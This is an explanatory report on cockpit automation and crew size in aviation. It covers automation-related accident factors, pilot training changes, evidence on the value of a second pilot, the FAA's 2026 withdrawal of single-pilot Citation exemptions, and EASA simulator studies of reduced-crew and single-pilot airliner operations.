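| Pilots not following the flight closely enough to take over | Over 50 percent |
| Wrong mode selected | 27 percent |
| Too much confidence in the automation | About 25 percent |

An accident can appear in more than one row. The group chose cases that involved the systems it was studying, such as autopilots and navigation computers, so these figures are not shares of all airline accidents. They also do not show how many accidents these systems prevented. The group credited automation with a significant part of the improvement in airline safety.

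The figures show that Flights 447 and 214 were not freak events. Pilots told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group why they sometimes leave the automation on when they should step in. Some lacked confidence in their own flying and had few opportunities to practice. Some airlines told pilots to use automation whenever possible, because it flies more precisely and reduces their workload. This policy probably makes ordinary flights a little safer but leaves pilots less prepared for unusual ones.

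Rules for checking the mode helped less than airlines had hoped. Some rules required pilots to call out every mode change, but observers found crews could follow the procedures correctly and still be confused. The crews who avoided confusion worked out in advance what the aircraft would do in each mode. Several airlines admitted they had concentrated so much on modes that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

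### What regulators and airlines changed

The group asked regulators to set standards for maintaining manual flying skills, and airlines to tell pilots when to fly by hand. In the longer term, it wanted manufacturers to build cockpits with fewer and simpler modes. The FAA's *Recommendation 16-10*, from an advisory committee on airline training, followed up by proposing policies and procedures for airlines.

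In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. That November, it issued a rule requiring simulator training in full stalls, unreliable airspeed and upsets, in which an aircraft pitches or banks far more than it should. The rule also required training for the pilot who monitors while the other flies. US airlines had until March 2019 to comply. European regulators introduced upset training for airline pilots in 2016 and extended it to new pilots in 2019. In 2022, the FAA published detailed guidance on manual flying and monitoring.

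These changes address weaknesses that the Air France crash exposed, but it is hard to tell from accident rates whether they work. Loss-of-control accidents have become rarer, but airlines were also replacing older jets with aircraft that have envelope protection. A better test would compare how trained and untrained crews handle a failure that neither group expected.

How pilots train probably matters as much as how often. In the 2014 experiment, pilots who said they practiced with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suggested that airlines might be rehearsing the same few familiar failures. A crew that has practiced the same stall many times, always expecting it, may still not recognize an unexpected one.

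### More practice or an automatic takeover?

One way to make takeovers safer is to keep pilots more involved, so that they are ready. The opposite approach is to automate the takeover as well.

Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period every shift, or practice in a simulator if that is impractical. Casner and colleagues recommended more practice in navigation and diagnosis, some of which pilots could do on an ordinary computer. They were less sure that people can learn to watch automation better, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails. Practice is therefore a more promising remedy than telling pilots to pay attention.

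Flying by hand can worsen performance when pilots are busy, though. In one experiment that Bainbridge describes, people performed a single control task better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. So pilots should practice when they are not busy. Modern arrival routes also give them fewer chances to practice, because some require such precision that hand flying is impractical or forbidden.

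*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a broader case for keeping people involved. It argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without people's ability to adapt. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the night before the first MAX crash relied on that ability. But the Air France pilot also departed from procedure when he pulled back on the stick, so adaptability helps only if the pilot understands the problem.

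For failures that become dangerous within seconds, Bainbridge instead wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She gave a nuclear reactor as an example of a system that can fail this quickly and said an aircraft was not one. Flight 447 suggests she was too optimistic about aircraft, because it went from steady cruise to the edge of a stall in less than a minute.

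An automatic takeover might well have saved that flight. The computers had already detected that the speed readings disagreed, and holding the nose angle and engine power steady for a minute would have given the probes time to clear. But computers can also act on false readings, as they did on Qantas Flight 72 when they pushed the nose down. Automating more takeovers would also leave pilots with even fewer to handle, and those would be the ones the designers had not foreseen.

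The better remedy therefore depends on how quickly the danger develops and whether engineers can anticipate it. In cruise, the two remedies can work together: the automation can keep the airliner steady and show the pilots what has failed while well-practiced pilots decide what to do. Close to the ground, pilots may not have time for that, and neither may an inattentive driver whose car is steering itself. When the Asiana crew noticed their low speed at 200 feet, the engines still needed several seconds to build up power. Fly-by-wire Airbus jets add full power automatically as they approach a stall, and a similar system that acted early enough could have saved Flight 214.

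## How much of the airline safety record is owed to the second pilot?

A second pilot almost certainly makes airline flying safer, but it is hard to tell by how much, because airliners always have at least two pilots and aircraft that fly with one differ from them in many other ways. Three pilots were watching Asiana Flight 214's approach, and none noticed in time that the plane was too slow, but nobody hears about the flights on which one pilot catches the other's mistake. The best evidence concerns pilots who fall ill.

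### What a second pilot adds

The second pilot's most constant job is cross-checking, which means verifying the other pilot's actions and decisions. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) call it a cornerstone of two-pilot flying in *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, written for European regulators. A pilot flying alone has to check their own work, and whatever caused a mistake can also make them miss it.

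*Accident Analysis*, from the business aviation magazine AIN, describes a pilot flying a Citation jet alone over Britain. As he climbed toward 43,000 feet, his speed fell to about 128 knots and then by another 10. Near the top of the climb, he checked the forecast on a tablet. The jet pitched down and rolled over five times, and the recovery damaged its wings. A second pilot might have been watching the speed while he looked at the tablet.

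The benefit of cross-checking depends on whether both pilots make the same mistakes. Suppose a captain makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 flights and the first officer catches nine out of ten. An uncorrected mistake then occurs once in 10,000 flights. But if half of the captain's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the first officer shares, and so misses, an uncorrected mistake occurs about once in 1,800 flights. The Asiana pilots, for example, all wrongly thought the automatic throttle was controlling their speed.

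A second pilot also shares the work. In *Analysis of Air Taxi Accidents (2004–2018) and Associated Human Factors*, Budde, Hinkelbein and Boyd (2021) note that this lets the pilot flying the aircraft concentrate on that task alone. This division of work matters most when something fails. On the Lion Air flight that survived an MCAS failure, the captain could deal with the trim because the first officer was flying.

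### Learning to speak up

A second pilot who notices a problem also has to make the captain listen. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer knew fuel was running low and mentioned it, but neither told the captain plainly that they had to land. The engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

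The previous year, two Boeing 747s had collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. One captain had started his takeoff without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway, but the captain dismissed the question.

After the Portland crash, the NTSB urged airlines to teach captains to involve their crews and teach other crew members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a training program in 1981. Other airlines followed, and the training became known as crew resource management (CRM). Junior pilots learn to state a concern clearly, propose a solution and persist if the captain does not respond. Captains learn to explain their plans and ask for objections. Both learn to divide the work so that someone is always flying the aircraft.

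Crew resource management (CRM) has limits. The Flight Safety Foundation (1993) warned that pilots may stop coordinating in an emergency because they are concentrating on the controls, and suggested that CRM may be most valuable for preventing emergencies. Two later accidents fit that warning. On Lion Air Flight 610, the captain did not answer when the first officer asked about returning to the airport, and on Air France Flight 447, neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning.

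The value of a second pilot therefore depends on training. Some of the improvement in airline safety since the 1980s may have come from crews working together better, with no change in the number of pilots.

### From five people to two

Airliners used to carry larger crews. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the Boeing Stratocruiser, a long-range airliner of the late 1940s, needed five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer who watched the engines and other systems, a navigator who worked out the aircraft's position with charts and a sextant, and a radio operator who tuned the communications equipment. An Airbus training executive told a conference in 2018 that crews went from five to three in the 1960s, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that flight engineers disappeared two decades later.

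The pilots' union, ALPA, resisted the last cut in crew size, from three people to two. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* says the first 737s had three-person crews, partly because of union policy. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) concluded that two pilots could safely fly a new jet, the DC-9-80. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) called this a blow to ALPA, which wanted a crew of three. The union says it accepted two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe.

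Supporters of single-pilot airliners see going from two pilots to one as a continuation of earlier crew cuts. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from the British aerospace research institute ATI, calls this trend "de-crewing". Accident rates kept falling as crews shrank, so ALPA's fears about two-person crews look exaggerated. But the earlier cuts left two pilots who could check each other, and either could land the aircraft alone. Going down to one pilot removes both safeguards unless a machine or someone on the ground can provide them.

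### Airlines and single-pilot flying

Small aircraft, most of which fly with one pilot, have far more accidents than airliners. In the table of US figures, the airline row uses numbers from the Flight Safety Foundation (1993), and the other rows come from *Accident Analysis* by AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners.

| Kind of flying | Years | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
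|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 1989 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Noncommercial jets | 2005–2014 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Noncommercial turboprops | 2005–2014 | 1.54 | 0.55 |
| All noncommercial airplanes | 2005–2014 | about 6 | more than 1.1 |

The airline figures are much older than the rest, and airlines have become safer since. Budde and colleagues put the accident rate in general aviation at more than 60 times the airline rate. The second pilot does not account for all of that difference.

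Air taxis, which are small chartered aircraft, show how much safety depends on factors other than a second pilot. Budde and colleagues found that private flights had about ten times as many accidents per hour as air taxis. The rate for private flights was still roughly seven times that of air taxis with piston engines, which did worse than other air taxis. Yet private flights and piston air taxis both usually have one pilot, and only 3 percent of the accidents to piston air taxis involved a crew of two.

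US rules for air taxis are stricter. Pilots need more experience and a commercial license, must take refresher training every year instead of every two years, and have limits on their working hours. They need an autopilot if they fly without a copilot, and they may not take off unless visibility at the destination is expected to be good enough when they arrive. These rules, together with the kind of pilot who flies for a living, probably explain much of the sevenfold gap.

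Jet air taxis did better still, with an accident rate 60 to 90 percent below that of piston and turboprop air taxis, and 97 percent of the jet accidents involved two-pilot crews. Budde and colleagues suspect that the second pilot helped. But the jet pilots who had accidents also had about three times as much experience flying in cloud as the piston pilots, and twice as many of them held the highest license. Jets can also climb above more of the weather, so the second pilot probably accounts for only part of the difference.

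Airlines have further advantages, including large maintenance departments, staff who plan each flight and closer government oversight. Rutten and colleagues write that regulators also accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, for example by allowing systems to fail more often. They add that in 2014 European regulators proposed at least 8 hours of initial CRM training for people who fly complex aircraft alone, compared with 24 for those who fly in crews.

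Crew size also cannot explain the nearly fortyfold gap between the jet accident rates of African and North Asian airlines, because they all use at least two pilots.

### The same jets with one pilot or two

A fairer test uses aircraft that may legally fly with one pilot or two. AIN examined accidents from 1977 to 2014 involving such business jets, including the Citation 501 and the Embraer Phenom 100.

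| | One pilot | Two pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 40 | 67 |
| Fatal accidents | 20 (50 percent) | 30 (45 percent) |
| Deaths | 58 | 102 |

AIN concluded that a second pilot brings only a slight safety advantage, but it lacked the figures needed to calculate accident rates, which are how much these jets flew with one pilot and how much with two. If one-pilot flights made up a share *p* of the flying, their accident rate was (40/67) × (1 − *p*)/*p* times that of two-pilot flights. Replacing 40/67 with 20/30 gives the ratio for fatal accidents.

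| Share of flying with one pilot | One-pilot accident rate relative to two-pilot | Same, for fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.4 times | 6.0 times |
| 20 percent | 2.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 37 percent | equal | 1.1 times |
| 50 percent | 0.6 times | 0.7 times |

AOPA says that no reliable source gives the number of flights or hours by crew size. Without those figures, the 107 accidents could mean either that a second pilot prevents most accidents or that flying with two pilots is more dangerous.

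AIN based its conclusion mainly on the share of accidents that killed someone. That share measures how severe accidents are, not how often they happen. If second pilots mainly prevented minor runway accidents, a larger share of the remaining accidents would be fatal, so two-pilot flying would look more dangerous even though it was safer. With so few accidents, chance could also easily explain a difference of five percentage points.

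AOPA found a much larger difference. Between 2005 and 2014, 31 percent of single-pilot accidents in noncommercial jets were fatal, compared with 12 percent of two-pilot accidents. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but it may partly reflect differences between aircraft, because AOPA's two-pilot group included larger jets that require two pilots. AIN compared the same models, so its figures are less likely to have this problem. For turboprops, AOPA found that 37 percent of single-pilot accidents and 30 percent of two-pilot accidents were fatal, a gap small enough to be chance.

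Business Jet Traveler's *Are Two Pilots Safer Than One?* reports that the same models have nearly equal shares of accidents with one pilot and with two. It repeats AIN's conclusion in almost the same words, so it is probably not independent evidence. It also claims that for a few models a second pilot does not lower the accident rate, but it gives no flying-time figures to support this.

The people who fly these jets differ too. Business Jet Traveler notes that owners who fly their own aircraft have proportionally more accidents than salaried pilots who fly the same types alone. Many company flight departments allow single-pilot flights only for maintenance or to move an empty aircraft. A useful comparison would need to account for who was flying and why, as well as the hours flown.

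Individual accidents can't settle the question either. AIN's study begins with the baseball player Thurman Munson, who died in 1979 when his Citation stalled short of a runway in Ohio. He was the only qualified jet pilot on board, but a flight instructor was sitting beside him. The instructor saw that the aircraft was too low and told Munson that the landing gear was still up. Munson lowered the gear, which made the aircraft sink faster, and never extended the flaps. A copilot trained on the jet might have spoken up sooner or noticed the flaps, though AIN points out that investigators did not say so.

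### When a pilot can no longer fly

The case for a second pilot is strongest when the other pilot becomes incapacitated. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), which advises manufacturers on crew size, gives NTSB figures for January 1980 to July 1989.

| Kind of flying | Cases of incapacitation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Private and other noncommercial | 262 | 180 |
| Charter and small commuter | 32 | 32 |
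| Scheduled airlines | 51 | 0 |

All 212 deaths occurred on single-pilot flights. In all 51 airline cases, the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally.

The contrast is probably exaggerated. The figures come from accident data, so they may leave out pilots who fell ill while flying alone but managed to land. Charter and commuter flying had 32 deaths in 32 cases, but some of those cases may not have been fatal, because one crash can kill several people. In noncommercial flying, nobody died in at least 82 of the 262 cases. Even so, it is hard to see how most of the 51 airline flights could have landed safely without another pilot, given the automation of the time.

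These figures allow a rough estimate of how much this safeguard reduces fatal accidents. The airlines had about five incapacitations a year and flew about 11 million hours in 1989, so one occurred about every two million hours. An aircraft with one pilot has half as many people who could fall ill, so the rate would be about one every four million hours. Large jets now have one fatal accident per nine million flights, or roughly 18 million hours if flights average two hours. If every incapacitation of a lone pilot caused a fatal crash, the fatal accident rate would be about five times what it is now. Automation that could reliably detect the incapacitation and land the aircraft would remove much of that extra risk.

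A second pilot does not always prevent an accident when the other pilot is incapacitated. DeJohn et al. (2018), in *Cardiac Inflight Incapacitations*, cite a study that attributed five airline accidents between 1961 and 1968, with 147 deaths, to a pilot's death or incapacitation. The record later improved. DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2005), in *In-flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, found 50 medical events between 1993 and 1998, two of which led to non-fatal accidents.

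Pilots can also become less capable without collapsing. Rutten and colleagues report a survey in which airline pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or about once a year for a pilot who flies 600 hours a year. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include tiredness, so most cases were presumably far less serious than the 51 in the FAA's data. But a pilot flying alone would have no colleague to notice the problem.

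US rules require manufacturers to show that one pilot can land an airliner safely if the other becomes incapacitated at any point in the flight. The FAA wrote in 1993 that its rules did not specifically forbid approving a large airliner for one pilot, but that it had been reluctant to approve one because of the record of pilots becoming incapacitated.

### The Citation exemptions

For over forty years the FAA let people fly alone in older Cessna Citation business jets that it had certified for two pilots. It gave Cessna the first exemption in 1984, saying that no data specifically showed that flying the smaller Citations with one pilot was less safe than flying the larger ones with two. It also expected the exemption to produce useful data. Later it gave exemptions to training companies, which could approve individual pilots to fly alone.

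The FAA withdrew the single-pilot exemptions on September 29, 2026. According to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, this affects about 1,250 aircraft. Their owners can still fly them with two qualified pilots.

FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives three main reasons:

- **Broken rules:** training companies kept incomplete records and gave required flight training in ground devices, and some examiners falsified records of pilots' tests. Of 14 holders in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get an extension.
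- **Weak oversight:** a training company had no further involvement with the pilots it approved, who might not know if its exemption had ended.
- **Accidents:** over 18 years, the older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of smaller Citations flown by one pilot.

Every flight in the accident comparison had only one pilot, so the comparison does not directly measure the value of a second. The smaller Citations include newer models designed for a single pilot, so the difference could come from the aircraft or the training. The FAA also calculated the accident rate per aircraft instead of per hour. If the older jets flew less, as old private aircraft often do, their hourly rate would be more than twice as high.

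The FAA also cited two crashes that the NTSB is still investigating. In May 2025 a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. The FAA said the pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. In December another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven people, including the retired racing driver Greg Biffle. The pilot's son was on board and had a pilot's license but was not qualified to be the copilot, according to *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026).

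Two industry groups, the National Business Aviation Association and Citation Jet Pilots, asked for a delay of at least 90 days. Ryan reports in *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (2026) that they objected because the FAA had not released its accident data, which made it hard to check the figures or to separate pilots who followed the rules from those who did not.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford defended the decision at an industry conference in October. According to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), he said Citations flown under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations. That would be direct evidence that a second pilot improves safety, but the FAA made a different comparison in its notice.

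Bedford said that flying under an exemption must be at least as safe as following the normal rule. He admitted that the FAA might have worked better with the industry, and agreed to keep talking. The industry groups proposed combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, an approval for modifying an existing aircraft design. Some other countries already use such certificates for single-pilot flying. Bedford said the idea deserved a closer look, but as of October 22 the FAA had announced no policy change or timetable, according to *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026).

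## Could automation replace the second pilot?

Several aircraft manufacturers want to automate enough of the second pilot's work that one person could be alone at the controls of an airliner for at least part of the flight. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. To change that, manufacturers would have to show an equivalent level of safety, meaning that flying with one pilot at the controls is at least as safe as flying with two.

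The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study on whether automation could replace the second pilot. Dutch and German aerospace research centers did most of the work between 2022 and 2025.

### How the proposals would work

Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) would leave one pilot alone only in cruise:

1. Both pilots take off and climb. In cruise, they check that the autopilot is on, that nothing important has failed and that they expect no bad weather.
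2. They discuss the next few hours, including where they could land in an emergency, and one of them goes to sleep.
3. The other flies alone for up to two and a half hours, while a monitoring system checks that this pilot is awake and well.
4. If something goes wrong, the pilot or the monitoring system wakes the colleague.
5. The colleague takes time to wake up properly, hears what has happened and goes back to work.

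Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would put only one pilot on board. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, consider several versions. They reject flying today's airliners with one pilot and no new equipment, because that would mean accepting the lower safety standard that regulators allow for small aircraft. They also reject giving each flight its own copilot on the ground, which would save no pilots and make teamwork harder. An airline could train a flight attendant as an emergency pilot, but would then need a trained attendant on every flight, including cargo flights.

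The remaining option for replacing the second pilot is automation, perhaps with a ground operator who looks after several flights and steps in when one has trouble. The operator would depend on a radio link that could fail or be attacked.

### The case for fewer pilots

On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns resting. If two pilots could cover such a flight, the airline would need a third to a half fewer pilots for it, which would cut costs and make a limited supply of pilots go further. In 2022 more than 40 countries asked ICAO, the UN aviation agency, to help make single-pilot airliners possible.

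The savings from eMCO depend on the legal limits on pilots' working hours. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed those limits would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training.

Supporters can also argue that eMCO extends something crews already do. European rules allow "controlled rest", in which, while one pilot flies, the other can nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover. An eMCO period would last about three times as long as the nap. The extra sleep might leave pilots fresher for landing, but Zon and Roelen could not tell whether crews would be less tired overall.

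Automation already does much of the work in the cockpit. Some Airbus aircraft can descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure and follow collision-avoidance commands on autopilot (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, 2024). Airbus also demonstrated automatic takeoffs guided by cameras in 2020. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said an eMCO aircraft should, among other things, detect a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduce workload and give more help with failures.

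### NASA's comparison of crew sizes

*An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct comparison of crew sizes. NASA and the FAA tested 18 airline crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, where they dealt with six kinds of failure as a normal pair, as a reduced crew or with one pilot alone. Lone pilots had a much higher workload than pairs, and rated safety and their own performance lower. But the pilots overcame every failure, whatever the size of the crew.

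One of the hardest failures was the loss of both generators, which left crews without an autopilot, automatic throttle or computed steering guidance. The crews considered the extra workload and the reduction in safety unacceptable when fewer than two pilots were available.

Boeing designed the 737 cockpit for two people, so a lone pilot might do better in a cockpit designed for one. The experiment tested removing a pilot and changing nothing else, which no manufacturer proposes for large airliners. The good outcomes don't show that flying alone is safe either. The pilots knew they were in a test, and even 100 simulated emergencies without a crash would be consistent with a true crash rate of 3 percent.

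### Nine first officers alone in an A350

EASA's researchers used a more automated aircraft, the Airbus A350. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) had nine crews each fly two eMCO scenarios in a simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone until something went wrong. After being called back, the captain had to wait 15 minutes before helping, to represent the time needed to wake up properly.

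In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill over the Atlantic while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious place to land. In the second, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second one began to leak as the captain sat down again, leaving the aircraft to rely on electrical backups.

| Pilot flying | Sick passenger | Hydraulic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Median mental demand while working alone, out of 10 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
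| Median mental demand after the captain resumed work | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Captains who helped before the 15 minutes were up | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Individual ratings varied widely around the medians. In the hydraulic scenario, two pilots rated the mental demand of working alone at 10, and two others rated it at zero. All nine switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot, but noticed the warning and switched it back on. Pilots said the A350's automation made the failure manageable, and one captain thought the failure would have been very hard to handle in an older A330 or A340.

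The lone pilots had more trouble deciding where to land. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose an airport before the captain could take part, and in four of those the crew later changed it. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. When the captain returned, the pilot had to go back through his reasoning to explain the decision, and he found the mistake himself.

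But the second pilot did not always improve the decision. Two of the other changes sent the aircraft to London, about an hour further away, despite an onboard warning to land as soon as possible. Three crews had left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, which made the nearer runways look too short. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews had left it out deliberately, or whether the longer flight was more dangerous than a landing with less margin.

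Pilots also have to decide when to wake their colleague. Four of the nine called the captain back early in the passenger's illness, and they tended to have less to do later. The other five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. First officers said they would feel pressure not to wake a captain without good reason. If an airline relied on eMCO to make a long flight legal, ending a rest period early could also leave the crew unable to reach the destination within its permitted working hours.

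No crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the experiment can't show how much worse one pilot did than two. It also didn't test the effects of sleep, because the captains spent their rest periods awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar.

### Waking up to an engine fire

A second experiment, in an A320 simulator, did include sleep (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). The researchers wanted ten crews to fly twice, once with an interrupted rest period and once without, but they recruited only five, and each crew flew once. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. At 6:30 the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit, wearing electrodes on his face, while the captain flew alone.

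The researchers wanted to see the effect of sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. For two crews, the rest period ended as planned, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes later. For the other three, the rest ended after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and the fire started three minutes later.

| Average time from the start of the fire | Rest ended as planned (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
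|---|---|---|
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent steps. Much of the difference in the last row, which covers a non-urgent step, comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes to clear the warning. But one of the three first officers who had just woken up did not feel fit to help, so the captain did both pilots' work and checked his own actions as best he could. With a normal crew, that problem would not have been apparent from the times alone.

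Sleep inertia could be worse than this in practice. Fischer and colleagues had sleep recordings from two of the three interrupted first officers, and both had woken from light sleep. Zon and Roelen cite earlier research in which the effects lasted up to 35 minutes. They doubt that a pilot would wait through a fixed recovery period during an emergency, and most of the captains in the A350 experiment didn't wait. They also warn that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly, so letting pilots decide when they have recovered wouldn't solve the problem.

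Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment probably exaggerated this, because the crews had slept for less than four hours beforehand and could not have coffee. It also had no comparison group of two pilots awake together, so its results cannot show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. But one captain reported feeling more alert after the rest period, partly from having company again.

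### How often do pilots become incapacitated?

Two of the EASA study's reports differ tenfold on how often airline pilots become medically incapacitated in flight. Roelen and colleagues give a rate of up to 0.45 per million flight hours, while Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give 0.45 per ten million. Both cite a 2004 FAA report by DeJohn and colleagues, who counted 39 incapacitations and 11 milder impairments among US airline pilots in six years.

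The higher rate is correct. It implies that US airlines flew about 14 million hours a year in the 1990s, which fits the 11 million they flew in 1989. The lower rate would require more than 140 million. With two pilots on board, 0.45 per million flight hours means each pilot becomes incapacitated about once every 4.4 million hours.

That figure covers recorded medical events. In late 2023 Roelen and colleagues surveyed European pilots and analyzed 6,300 responses. On average, respondents reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once every 20 years. At their typical 500 flying hours a year, that is hundreds of times the recorded medical rate. Pilots who had experienced a colleague's incapacitation may have been more likely to respond, and some gave extreme answers. Respondents also interpreted "incapacitation" broadly. Of the 4,161 who described a type of incapacitation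 or impairment, 39 percent mentioned fatigue and 28 percent stomach illness. More than 3,000 had seen a colleague with closed eyes.

A monitoring system would therefore have to deal with sleepy pilots far more often than with heart attacks.

### Can a machine notice as fast as a colleague?

Zon and Roelen propose that a machine should detect incapacitation as well as a fellow pilot does, in about 90 seconds on average. That benchmark comes from a 1971 simulator study in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated. Their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice.

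The alternatives all have weaknesses:

- **Cameras** can measure blinking and how far the eyelids close, but sunglasses and changing light may confuse them.
- **Monitoring of the controls** can reveal strange inputs, but a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for long periods in cruise.
- **A button that the pilot must press regularly**, as in some trains, can interrupt other work, and people may learn to press it without thinking.
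- **Visits from cabin crew** every 15 minutes would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, five times the benchmark. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A second pilot can notice odd behavior or a change in skin color, then ask a question and judge the answer.

A monitor that wrongly reported a medical emergency once in 10,000 hours would give about 440 false alarms for every real medical incapacitation. During eMCO, each false alarm would wake the resting pilot. On a single-pilot flight, it could make the computers take control from a healthy pilot.

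Some emergencies leave no time to wake a sleeping pilot. If an airliner suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask before becoming unable to act, so the aircraft may have to descend by itself.

The pilot flying must also stay strapped in during eMCO in case of turbulence. Pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, so a two-and-a-half-hour period alone would be too long for many of them. A pilot who can't wait would have to hand over to a colleague who has just woken up.

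### Must a single-pilot aircraft be able to fly itself?

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck argue that an airliner can be safe with one pilot only if it can manage without one. The pilot might collapse at any moment, so the aircraft would have to be able to continue or abandon a takeoff, choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. The pilot would then be useful mainly for making decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen.

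The first part of this argument is strong. Regulators already assume that the second pilot will nearly always save the flight, as the usual reasoning behind a medical standard called the 1 percent rule shows:

1. A pilot at the limit of the standard has a 1 percent chance of becoming incapacitated in a year, which is about one in a million per hour.
2. With two pilots, a sudden collapse is dangerous mainly near the ground, during about a tenth of the flight. That reduces the risk to one in ten million.
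3. The other pilot fails to recover the aircraft about once in 100 such cases, which brings the risk down to one in a billion per flight hour. This is the usual limit for a catastrophic failure.

If nobody else on board can land the aircraft, a pilot's collapse in cruise is deadly too. To bring the risk down to one in a billion, automation would have to save the aircraft in at least 999 of every 1,000 collapses.

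The same reasoning is much weaker for eMCO, because a second pilot is asleep on board and can be woken. The aircraft would need to keep itself safe for some minutes, or longer if that pilot was slow to become alert, but it would not have to land itself.

The second part of the argument, about what the remaining pilot is for, goes too far. An automatic system can be reliable enough for a rare emergency but far too unreliable for everyday flying. Suppose a system crashed once in every 1,000 flights it flew. As a backup for a pilot who becomes incapacitated once in 4.4 million hours, it would cause a crash about once in 4.4 billion hours. If it flew every flight, and flights averaged two hours, it would crash once in 2,000 hours. Some small aircraft already have emergency landing systems that work as this kind of backup, and the pilots of those aircraft still do valuable work on ordinary flights.

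A backup system's task is also simpler if it rarely has to handle a sick pilot and a damaged aircraft together. The two problems would usually be unrelated, in which case the combination would be extremely rare. But smoke or a loss of cabin pressure can disable the pilot and create an emergency at the same time, so designers could not assume that the aircraft would be working normally when the pilot collapsed.

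As automation improves, however, the lone pilot's work would move toward what Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe. That would be a problem because a second opinion can help most with unexpected decisions. In the A350 experiment, the lone pilots carried out the hydraulic checklists correctly, but half of their early choices of airport changed after a discussion with the captain. As Bainbridge warned, a pilot who mostly watches the automation could also be bored and out of practice when a difficult decision is needed.

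Software could provide some of that second opinion. Pilots in the experiment suggested a system that would compare airports by weather, runway length and the condition of the aircraft. It could have warned the first officer that Lisbon was closed. It is harder to program a check for a problem nobody has thought of. Zon and Roelen agree that machines could check some predictable tasks, but found no system that could check every decision a colleague can.

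### What EASA concluded

In June 2025 EASA reported that equivalence between extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests, and two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, within the limits of the research. It listed five problem areas: detecting incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checking, and physiological needs. The researchers concluded that several significant issues would have to be solved before single-pilot flights.

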